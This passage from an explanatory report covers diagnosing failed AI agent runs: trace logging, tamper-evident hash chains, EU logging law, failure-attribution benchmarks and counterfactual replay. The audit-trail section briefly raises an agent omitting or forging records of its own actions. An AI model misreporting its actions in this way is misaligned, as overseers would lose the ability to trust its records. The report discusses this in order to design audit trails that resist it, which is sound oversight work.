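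OpenTelemetry leaves this content out because it is often large and sensitive. Its conventions suggest recording the content directly on the spans only where the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, for example before a product launches. For live systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, they recommend storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. The refund agent would need to store its text separately because its context includes customers' messages.

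Monitoring software may also be set to shorten messages before storing them. If it shortens the order tool's documentation, the log will look as though the scaffold had cut the unit off, even if the model received the full text. To save money, operators often keep only a sample of their traces, and they may choose the sample when a span begins, before anyone knows how the run will end. If a shop keeps one trace in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it discarded the trace of this run.

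Some of the less sensitive fields are still useful. The conventions have separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded, so an investigator can see that a request for "gpt-4" went to "gpt-4-0613". They also recommend recording the length of the model's input. If the input at step 3 was shorter than in similar runs, that is weak evidence that the scaffold cut something out.

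Nesting shows which operation started which, but not where a value came from. The payout took its amount from the agent's reasoning at step 3, but the tree shows the two only as siblings in the same run. For work shared between agents, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, recommends that the calling agent create the `invoke_agent` span and that the called agent record its own operations under its own name. This shows the handover but not what authority came with it. Kühlewind and Birkholz say existing methods for passing trace identifiers between systems need extending to cover identity, delegation and permissions.

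The conventions are also still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and reorganised the chat history. An earlier design logged every message as a separate event, and long conversations produced so many events that engineers found them hard to search. Later versions added a span for retrieving documents and one for whole workflows. Older monitoring software keeps using the old names unless someone changes a setting, so the same fact may have different names in two logs of the same process.

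OpenTelemetry has moved its conventions for generative AI to their own repository, according to *Moved*, a notice on the project's site. The software company TrueFoundry (2026) found that, as of 21 August 2026, the conventions were still labelled "Development" there and the repository had no official release. A team can use them now, but it should record which version each log follows.

### Hash chains

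A trace is of little use as evidence if someone can secretly change it. For example, an employee embarrassed by the overpayment might edit the log so that the payout reads €48. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable.

A hash function H turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Common functions such as SHA-256 give a completely different value if a single character changes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. In a hash chain, each value depends on the current record and on the value before it:

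h_i = H(record_i, h_(i−1))

In a toy version, each record is a number r, the starting value h₀ is 0, and H(r, h) is the remainder when r + 7h is divided by 97.

| Record | Original r | Original hash | Hash if the payout reads 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The order tool returns 4800 | 4800 | 47 | 47 |
| 2. The agent pays 4800 | 4800 | 85 | 86 |
| 3. The agent sends the email | 1 | 14 | 21 |

The employee changes record 2 but leaves the stored hashes alone. A checker who recomputes the hashes gets 86 for record 2, but the log has 85, so the record no longer matches its hash. With the toy function, it is easy to change a record without changing its hash, by adding 97 to the record, but nobody knows a comparable way to do this with SHA-256.

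The employee could also recompute the hashes and replace 85 and 14 with 86 and 21, and the altered chain would pass the check. To prevent this, the shop has to put the final hash somewhere the employee can't change it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, recommends storing a hash of the whole session in a separate system that allows only additions. The draft also provides for digital signatures and for timestamps from an outside authority.

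In Sharif's format, each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the entire previous record, including that record's own link to its predecessor. A checker recomputes every link and confirms that the timestamps never decrease and that each record refers to the one before it. If the agent crashes and can't write a record, it must add an entry about the gap when it resumes.

None of this proves that an entry was true when it was written. The agent's case note wrongly gives the refund due as €4,800, and an intact chain would preserve that error. Nor does a chain prove that the log is complete. If the agent paid a second customer and nothing recorded the payment, the remaining entries would still link without a break.

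The risk of omissions depends partly on who writes the log. Sharif allows an agent to record its own actions at the two lowest of five trust levels, but warns that it could leave things out. At higher levels, a separate component should write the records, such as a gateway that sees each request before passing it on. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft on the IETF's site, has the log's operator sign the entries so that an agent can't forge records of its own actions. These arrangements help only with traffic that the separate component can see, so if the agent can reach the payout service by another route, the gateway's log won't include those requests.

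An entry made only after a payment can't prove that anyone checked the payment first. For high-risk systems, Sharif therefore requires one record before any action that moves money and expects another after it. If the confirmation got lost, the shop would still know from the first record that a payment might have gone out.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. It includes a way to confirm what software was running, and its configuration, when an action took place. That could establish which version of the refund agent made the payment, but not why the model misread the amount.

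A more basic drawback of Sharif's format for diagnosis is that it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit records. The entry for the payout would contain only hashes of the request and the model's reasoning, not the figure "4800.00". An operator who wants the text for debugging has to keep it in a separate system linked to the trail. An investigator can then check the stored text against the hashes to confirm that it is the original. Without the stored text, the investigator could confirm that the agent called the payout tool but could not read the request or the reasoning.

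### Draft standards and European law

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft expires after six months unless its author updates it. The IETF's site lists Sharif's draft and Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft as individual drafts with no publication stream, so neither is an IETF standard. The 19 August 2026 version of Sharif's draft expires on 19 February 2027.

An attempt to start joint work on the subject has also failed for now. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a meeting to form an IETF working group, arguing that existing logs and permission systems each capture part of what an agent does but give no common way to connect a user's intention with the resulting action. The IETF's record of the request changed to "Declined" on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their draft in September, but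 a common standard is probably some way off.

European law sets some minimum requirements for logs but doesn't prescribe a format. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't require a record of everything a model reads. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems.

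These duties were due to apply from August 2026, the date Sharif's draft still gives. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A refund agent probably falls into neither group, so the shop would have to decide for itself what to log.

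Article 73 covers serious incidents with high-risk systems. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

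### Privacy, retention and size

The fullest record is the best for diagnosis, but it also contains the most information about other people. For the refund agent, it includes the customer's complaint, order and payment details. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that identifiers connecting records across services also let those services follow a user's activity from one service to another. Even without the text, someone who sees the links between records can tell how large a task was and who took part. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to connect the records, or encrypting the identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them.

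Replacing text with hashes gives limited protection. If a request contains only an amount and a currency, anyone can hash likely amounts until one matches. Sharif's draft describes the hashes as impossible to reverse, but it also tells operators to treat hashed records as possible personal data.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as data a company must keep by law. Erasing an entry would normally break a hash chain. Sharif's solution is a "tombstone", a record that keeps the entry's original identifier, time and hash but not its content. The checker then accepts the break. An investigator can see that someone removed an entry and what reason they gave, but can't tell from the chain whether the reason was genuine.

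Providers often delete the data sooner than that. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. The bookkeeper found the overpayment after eleven days, within the 30-day period, but a quarterly check could have come too late. The shop can keep its own copy of everything its scaffold sends and receives, though this copy may not include the model's full reasoning.

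Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a standard period and extending that period when an investigation begins. They also recommend keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. The refund agent would be a good candidate for longer retention, because it can move money and its errors may go unnoticed until someone checks the accounts.

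Longer retention raises storage costs, which also depend on how the shop stores the context. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Saving the whole context at every step would take 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens. Saving only the new text at each step would take 200,000, about a fiftieth as much. The second method preserves the same information as long as the shop also saves a full copy whenever the scaffold condenses or edits the context.

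A 200,000-token record of one run is about 150,000 words, at roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, and would take ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. Comparing it with the tool documentation or with other cases would take longer still. A shop with thousands of refunds can afford to store such records, but it can't have people read them all, so it needs a way to find the few steps worth reading.

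## Tests of finding the faulty step from the record

A language model can read a long transcript much faster than a person, so researchers have tested whether models can find the faulty step. They call this task failure attribution: naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. To score the answers, they need failed runs for which people have already identified both.

### The Who&When benchmark

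Zhang and colleagues, who defined the decisive error, built the test that most later work uses. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and answered questions that required tools such as web search. Of the runs, 126 come from Captain-Agent, software that assembles a new team of agents for each task, and these have at most ten steps. The other 58 come mostly from Magentic-One, a fixed team under a lead agent. Their median length is 32 steps and the longest has 130, according to Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*

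Three experts labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They worked in several rounds, marking the labels they were unsure about and settling those together. Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having a model find the same answers:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and decides whether the decisive error has just occurred. It stops at the first "yes", so it may never see how the run ended.
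- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the transcript contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

Binary search needs few decisions, but one wrong decision sends it to the wrong part of the transcript. Searching a 128-step run takes seven decisions. If each had an independent 80% chance of being right, all seven would be right only 21% of the time.

The first results, from 2025, are now out of date. The best score for naming the agent at fault was 53.5%, from the all-at-once method, and the best for naming the faulty step was 14.2%, from the step-by-step method. Naming the agent is easier partly because there are fewer candidates. The long runs have about six agents on average but dozens of steps.

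### Newer models and linear probes

By October 2026, newer models did much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find the faulty step in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). GPT-5.6 Terra named the labelled step in 52.4% of the short transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the long ones. Picking a step at random scores about 16% on the short transcripts and 6% on the long ones, according to *ReCast*.

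Zheng and colleagues don't state how many transcripts they tested, but their percentages fit 63 short and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark. The best scores would then be 33 out of 63 and 11 out of 28. With so few transcripts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 40% to 64% for the short ones and 24% to 58% for the long ones. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on long transcripts by only one transcript. Anthropic has since released newer models that may score higher, including the Opus 5.5 in Rupawalla's banking tests.

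The study's main question was whether a model that names the wrong step nevertheless has the information to name the right one. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Zheng and colleagues had seven small open models read the transcripts, and saved the activations at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

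s(x) = w · x + b

Here x is the rescaled list of activations for one step. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that labelled failing steps score high and all others score low. On a new transcript, the probe selects the step with the highest score.

The probes found the faulty step far more often than the same models named it when prompted. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in 14.3% of short transcripts with the best of three prompting methods, while a probe on its activations found it in 47.6%. Across the seven models, the best prompting method for each reached 11% to 24% on short transcripts, and the probes reached 37% to 48%. On long transcripts, prompting reached 4% to 18% and the probes reached 18% to 29%.

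Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on transcripts with labelled answers while the prompted models were not. A probe could have learned what this benchmark's annotators tend to mark, such as steps at a certain point in a run. Zheng and colleagues also tested probes at two places in every layer and don't state how they chose the one they report. If they chose it by its test score, the published figures are too high.

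Another experiment gives their reading some support. Attention heads are the parts of a model that control which earlier text it draws on. In each small model, Zheng and colleagues identified heads that tended to focus on the failing step, took a vote among them on which step had failed, and altered the model's computation to push its written answer towards the winning step. This raised Qwen 7B's score on short transcripts from 14.3% to 30.2%, so the model can use some of this information in its answers. But choosing the heads also required labelled transcripts, so the experiment doesn't separate the information the model already had from the information the labels supplied.

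### What complete records add

The Who&When transcripts contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such records. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, so for its runs the task is to name the responsible component, such as the planner.

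Software placed between the agents and the model recorded every request and response, so each step includes its full context. TraceElephant also has general information about each system, including its design and configuration, and a working copy that investigators can run again. In the main comparison, an investigating agent searched the same records with different parts removed:

| What the investigating agent could see | Right agent | Right step |
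|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| No general information about the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The complete record raises step accuracy by 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 76%. The relative gain in agent accuracy is only 22%. Removing just the inputs eliminates 11 of those 13 points. This fits the refund example, where you need the exact context to tell whether the model ignored the unit or never received it.

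Step accuracy rose to 33% when the investigator could rerun the system from a suspected step. (DoVer, a debugging system, also tests suspected causes by intervening in a run.) When the investigator wasn't given the correct answer to the original task, its accuracy on the complete record fell from 30% to 26%. The refund shop has that answer because it knows the lamp cost €48.

Even with complete records, the investigator missed the labelled step about two times in three. It had most trouble with early errors in the Magentic-One runs, finding 8% of them, compared with 52% of late errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a wrong assumption may have no visible effect until later steps fail. The other two systems did not show this pattern.

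The better prompting method also changed. On these records, the all-at-once method found 28% of the faulty steps and the step-by-step method found 17%, whereas the step-by-step method did better in the original Who&When tests. A likely reason is that repeatedly adding full contexts can give the model more text than it can use well, so more information helps only if the investigator has a workable way to search it.

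### Searching along dependencies

*FALAT* searches for the faulty step by tracing how information passes between steps. An LLM first writes how the task should go, based on the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer. It doesn't see the steps in between, so the agents' mistaken reasoning can't mislead it at this stage. It then summarises the transcript at two levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.

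For pairs of suspicious steps, the LLM labels whether the later step builds on the earlier one, repeats it, corrects it, is unrelated to it, or introduces a new error. Another label marks results that no later step uses. In the refund run, the payout, the check and the email all build on the €4,800 in the case note, so FALAT should treat them as carrying an error that began at step 3. The LLM keeps up to three candidates, judges whether correcting each would have led to the right outcome, and compares its choice with the neighbouring steps. It doesn't rerun the system, so it can only predict the corrected outcome.

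FALAT's best scores on Who&When are 46.0% for short runs and 29.1% for long ones. The version that scored 29.1% placed 49.1% of its answers on long runs within five steps of the labeled step. An answer that close could save a person a lot of reading in a 130-step transcript.

The dependency labels account for only part of this performance. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the model, removing them lowered the score on short runs from 42.0% to 37.3%, while removing the layered summaries lowered it to 31.7%. The best models that Zheng and colleagues prompted directly scored higher than FALAT, though on a smaller sample. But FALAT ran on weaker models, so this comparison doesn't show whether its search would help a stronger one.

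### Checking each step against constraints

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit rules to look for errors. An LLM writes some of the rules in advance, from the tools' descriptions and any written policy. It writes others as it goes through the run, based on the task and the results so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step passes or fails.

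In one AgentRx example, a shopping assistant looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx generates a rule that counts the options in the tool's result and compares the total with the reported 11. Ordinary code can check some such rules, and an LLM has to judge the others. AgentRx then uses an LLM again, as a judge, to go through the violations and the evidence for each and select the first step that explains the failure. The judge can disregard a violation if the rest of the run suggests that it did no harm.

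Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over earlier methods in locating the step. A person can also check each violation their approach finds, because it comes with the part of the record that supports it. But a generated rule can repeat the agent's mistake, just as the shop's block on refunds above the order amount would fail if its programmer didn't know about the cents. If the tool's documentation gives the unit, the LLM could write a rule that converts cents to euros first, and step 3 would violate it. Otherwise, the LLM would have to notice that €4,800 is a strange price for a lamp.

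### Learning with and without step labels

Like the probes, ReCast learns from a model's activations. It uses a small network trained on 2,540 runs, including 1,496 failures with labelled steps. It found the right step in 45.4% of the short Who&When runs and 33.3% of the long ones. It can also rank the steps most likely to be at fault. On TraceElephant's Captain-Agent runs, its first choice was right 36% of the time, and its top five included the labelled step 78% of the time. However, the median run there has only 13 steps, so five is a large share.

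Labeling the faulty step in a run takes a lot of time. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 62.5 hours on 170 runs, or about 22 minutes each. Establishing whether a run failed often takes much less work, so Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues developed SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step.

Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the common patterns in the activations mainly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP gives each step a score S that is high when the step fits a selected set of these patterns poorly. A late step can look stranger than the error that led to it, however. SOAP therefore passes some suspicion back to earlier steps, using the model's attention to estimate how much each later step drew on them:

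new score of step i = S(i) + γ × (weighted average of S over the later steps that drew on i)

The number γ sets how much the scores of later steps add to an earlier step's suspicion score. Suppose that in the refund run the note at step 3 scores 2.5, the payout at step 4 scores 3, the check scores 1, and γ is 0.6. The payout gives 80% of its attention to the note, and the check divides its attention equally between the note and the payout. Ignoring the last two steps, the weighted average for the note is (0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 1.3, or 2.23. Adding 0.6 times this average raises the note's score to 3.84. The same calculation raises the payout's score to 3.6, so the note now scores higher than the payout.

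With a model of 9 billion parameters, SOAP found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones. Passing suspicion back added about 8 points on the short runs but only 1 on the long ones. SOAP still depends on some labels, because it uses labelled steps from a fifth of each dataset to choose its settings. These settings greatly affect accuracy. On short runs, before any suspicion was passed back, SOAP found the faulty step 6.4% of the time with a poor choice of patterns and 39.2% with the selected one.

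| Method | Uses step labels | Short Who&When runs | Long Who&When runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 16% | 6% |
| Best directly prompted models, Zheng and colleagues | No | 52% | 39% |
| Probes on seven small models, Zheng and colleagues | For training | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| FALAT, best versions | No | 46% | 29% |
| ReCast | For training | 45% | 33% |
| SOAP, 9-billion-parameter model | To choose settings | 48% | 34% |

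The test runs differ somewhat between rows, so small differences in results mean little. The best results are close together even though the methods work very differently, possibly because the labels and incomplete records limit them all.

### Disagreement about the right answer

Chen and colleagues measured how closely their annotators agreed before the annotators discussed the cases. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was faulty. If experts often choose different steps, a competent person might have given some of the answers that are marked wrong when a method gives them.

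People seem to agree more readily on what kind of failure occurred. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports agreement of 0.929, on a similar scale, for sorting failures in a software engineering benchmark. Barke and colleagues report 0.89 on 30 runs, using nine categories of failure. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also class TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, as work on kinds of failure. But a category can be too broad to guide a repair. "Misinterpretation of tool output" covers a fifth to a third of the failures in each of Barke and colleagues' four groups of runs. It would fit the refund error whichever of the four causes produced it.

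Some of the disagreement about steps comes from the rules for labelling them. Suppose a second agent had checked the case note before the payout and approved the €4,800. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error would still be the note at step 3, because correcting it would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because they consider the run recoverable until the component responsible for catching the mistake fails to do so.

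Barke and colleagues look for the earliest failure from which the agents never recover, so they dispute one of Who&When's labels. In that run, the lead agent got past the labelled failure by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-handling one. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an error involving an invented file path. A method that named this later step would be marked wrong on Who&When but correct on AgentRx. A method trained on one benchmark's labels can therefore learn that benchmark's convention as well as how to diagnose errors.

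All three rules produce a single step per run, but many runs contain several errors. Barke and colleagues' annotators marked every failure in 44 Magentic-One runs and found 295, with at least two in 68% of the runs. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs have no single turning point, which raises the same difficulty. A method that identified two faults, both necessary for the failure, would get credit for at most one.

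### Planted errors and old agents

Researchers can avoid disputes about labels by planting the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replayed successful runs exactly up to some point and then injected a failure, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. *AgenTracer* also uses planted faults to create training data.

Planted errors seem easier to find than agents' own mistakes. After training on part of Who&When Pro, ReCast found the right step in 91.4% of the remaining test runs, about twice its score on the short runs of the original benchmark. Training doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted step by step and without training on similar runs, scored 63.6% on Who&When Pro and 32.0% on the short original runs. Random choice also does better on Who&When Pro, at 25.7%, so part of the difference probably comes from having fewer steps to choose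 from. Planted errors may also clash with the steps around them more than an agent's own mistakes do. A score of 91% on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method could diagnose nine out of ten natural failures.

Most of the natural failures in these tests are old. GPT-4o produced both the Who&When runs and the 39 retail runs in AgentRx's benchmark. The 44 Magentic-One runs in AgentRx's benchmark come from Who&When, so good results on both benchmarks are partly results on the same runs. The models that Zheng and colleagues prompted are about two years newer than the agents they were diagnosing. A company would more often use a current model to investigate an agent of similar ability, and whatever misled the agent might also mislead the model investigating it.

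According to Who&When Pro, failures also become subtler as agents become more capable. Transcripts are getting longer too, and test scores are already lower on long runs. In August 2026, Huo and colleagues still listed finding root causes in long runs as an open problem, since a single transcript can exceed 100,000 tokens. SOAP's tests limited the model to 8,192 tokens of context at a time.

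## Experiments on whether a correct diagnosis leads to a repair

When a method's answer matches a benchmark's label, the method has chosen the same step as a human annotator, but the run might still have failed if the agent had acted differently at that step. To find out, researchers have to change the action and let the agent continue from there.

### Counterfactual replay

Researchers call this procedure counterfactual replay. For the refund run, it would work like this:

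1. The shop builds a test copy of its order, note and payout tools, so that no replay sends real money.
2. It restores the state just before step 3. The agent's context contains the order and the policy, and the case note doesn't exist yet.
3. It replaces the agent's note of €4,800 with a note of €48.00.
4. The same agent, with the same instructions and settings, continues on its own until it closes the case.
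5. The shop repeats this several times, does as many reruns without the correction, and compares how often the customer gets the wrong amount.

The measured effect of the correction depends on how the shop does the reruns without it. If the shop puts the €4,800 note back and lets the agent continue from there, the agent pays the wrong sum every time, so the correction lowers the failure rate by 100 percentage points. This measures how much the mistake mattered once the agent had made it. If the agent instead writes the note again, as in Shah's method, it misreads the amount in only one run out of five, so the correction lowers the failure rate by 20 points compared with simply trying again.

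Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on the first comparison. Their agents work in the back office of a simulated online shop, where they pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. Canale and Soulis selected 62 runs in which an agent failed consistently, and 13 models each proposed one replacement action per run. The software re-executed the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checked that every tool result matched the record exactly. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own action:

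causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, but the differences among the 13 models were too small to establish a ranking. In the control, the software restarted runs at a random step and kept the original action, and the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a control, researchers could credit these successes to a diagnostic method that had no effect.

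A wrong diagnosis can also make things worse. In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Nine models replaced the email, and after each replacement the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one in five under the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead edited the previous step, raising the refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then succeeded in none of five continuations, compared with three of five with the original refund.

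Canale and Soulis also scored the models by how often they chose the same step as most of the other models, much as a labeled benchmark would. GPT-6 Astra ranked first by this measure but eighth by repair, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43. Part of the disagreement is noise, because the ranking by repair is unreliable.

Replacing a step can fix the outcome even if the error began earlier. If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step counts as a success in replay. Correcting the payment helps one customer, but the shop also needs to know about the skipped policy to protect later customers.

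### Why one successful rerun proves little

Suppose the shop adds a sentence to the refund agent's instructions and reruns the case, and this time the customer gets €48. With a failure rate of 20%, the agent would have got this right 80% of the time without the new sentence. The shop would need 14 correct reruns in a row before an unchanged agent had less than a 5% chance of doing the same, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044.

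A success after an edit looks more convincing if the agent fails 90% of the time, but someone who tries ten useless edits, rerunning the agent once after each, still has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success.

Some methods accept a repair if two of three reruns succeed. A useless edit would pass this test about 3% of the time for the agent that fails 90% of the time, and about 90% of the time for the refund agent. Passing is therefore weak evidence of a repair unless we know how often the agent succeeds without the edit.

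Successful runs can be just as unstable. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by multi-agent systems three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measured the effect of accepting a repair too quickly. They generated many possible one-step repairs for each failed run in two simple simulated worlds, and used separate reruns to measure how much each repair helped. Rules that accept a repair after one success, or after two in three, selected repairs that added 23 to 58 percentage points less to the success rate than repairs chosen by comparing many reruns. These rules stop at a repair that is good enough to pass, even if another would work better. Comparing all the candidates with just three reruns each reduced the shortfall to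 7 to 11 points.

### Why a complete record may not replay

A replay can differ from the original run even if the operator recorded everything the agent read and wrote, because the tools may have changed. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but rejected the request made during the replay because it had received too many.

Software may also depend on chance in ways that go unrecorded. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed program instead of a model. They saved 24 states of an environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each state and continued the run. When 5% of tool calls failed, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and when 20% failed, 20 of the 24 did. The saved state lacked the position in the random number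 sequence that determined which calls would fail. Saving this position too removed every difference.

Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, because all the copies started wrong in the same way and agreed in all 24 states. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing an unedited replay with the original run, and they found no earlier replay method for agents that reported this comparison. In their test, the differences between the replay and the original run didn't change the final result, so the effect on real agents is unknown. Averaging over several replays doesn't solve this kind of problem either, because it reduces random noise but generally can't remove a systematic error (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026).

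The model is another source of differences. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can slightly change a sum. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers usually process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order of the additions. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything the agent does afterwards may change. Luan and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero, which should have made it always choose the most likely text. In one case, three replays with identical histories still gave three different answers. Rounding could explain this, though they didn't establish the cause.

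The shop must restore the agent's environment as well as its context. If it corrects the figure in the context but leaves €4,800 in the stored case note, the agent may later find a contradiction that could not have arisen in a real run.

Finally, the provider may have withdrawn the model or updated it under the same name. Anyone can keep an exact copy of an open-weight model, whose trained numbers are public, but not of a model that runs only on its provider's servers. A repair that works for a replacement model may not have worked for the agent that failed. Liao and Liang gave one agent in their household simulation a round of further training, then used reruns of the new version to choose repairs for the old one. These repairs added 55 to 60 points less than those chosen with the old version's own reruns. Repairs chosen using a larger model from the same family were also worse, by 25 points.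 All the agents they repaired were small, so the losses may differ for current agents.

### AgenTracer

*AgenTracer*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses replay to produce training data. Its developers collected runs from six multi-agent systems on programming, maths and general tasks. For each failed run, a language model that has the correct solution proposes a small correction to each step in order. The software applies each correction and simulates the rest of the run. The first step whose correction leads to success counts as the decisive error. The developers also corrupted steps in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs.

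The developers used reinforcement learning on these runs to train AgenTracer-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Half of the reward depends on naming the right agent, and half on how close the chosen step is to the labelled one. A guess one step off receives 61% of the step reward, and one two steps off receives 14%.

When it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, AgenTracer-8B found the labelled step in 19% of the programming runs, 58% of the maths runs and 36% of the general runs set aside for testing. On Who&When, it found the step in 37% of the short runs and 21% of the long ones, scores that newer models have since exceeded.

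The labels are subject to the single-rerun problem because the published procedure stops at the first success. If each rerun had a 20% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction, at least one of the first five corrections would succeed 67% of the time, and the label could be assigned to a step unrelated to the failure.

*AgenTracer* also tests whether its diagnoses help systems that have failed a task. AgenTracer-8B analysed the transcript of the failed attempt, and the system received this analysis before trying again, for up to three rounds. The paper reports gains of 4.8% to 14.2% across three systems. Two older methods, in which GPT-4.1 criticised the failed attempt, did worse, and one of them lowered a system's score by 5.5% on general tasks. These results suggest that AgenTracer's feedback was better than that of the older methods. But the main comparison has no group that tried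 again without feedback, using the same amount of computing, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more attempts.

### DoVer

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. A team of agents often abandons one plan and tries another, so DoVer first splits a failed run into separate attempts. For each attempt, an LLM suggests which step went wrong and rewrites either the lead agent's plan or its instructions to another agent. DoVer then restores the state saved before that step and runs the team from there three times with the rewritten plan or instructions.

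Of the edited reruns, 17.6% succeeded on two sets of harder research tasks, 27.5% on an easier set, and 49.0% on school maths problems with a different agent system. A failed task could have several edited reruns, so these figures don't give the share of failed tasks that DoVer repaired.

DoVer counts a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts a diagnosis as refuted if the team carried out the edit in at least two runs but made little or no further progress. On the 234 attempts from the three sets of research tasks, the results were:

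| Result of the test | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 49 | 21% |
| Partly confirmed, with clear progress but too few successes | 16 | 7% |
| Refuted | 46 | 20% |
| Undecided | 123 | 53% |

In one refuted case, the LLM blamed the web-browsing agent for not finding a file that the agent had already opened. Telling the agent to open the file changed nothing.

Many cases remained undecided because the agents couldn't carry out the edited instructions. One edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and moved down only one screen. After Ma, Zhang and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three previously undecided cases. The agent's actions alone would not have explained these failures, because its tools lacked the necessary abilities.

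DoVer's main experiments also lack plain retries, so they don't show how often the team would have succeeded from the same restored state without an edit. Chance may therefore explain some of the 49 confirmed diagnoses. On one of the harder sets, two methods that had a model criticise and revise the final answer repaired none of the 26 failed tasks, but they acted after the run had ended, so they don't provide the missing comparison.

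### Targeted edits compared with plain retries

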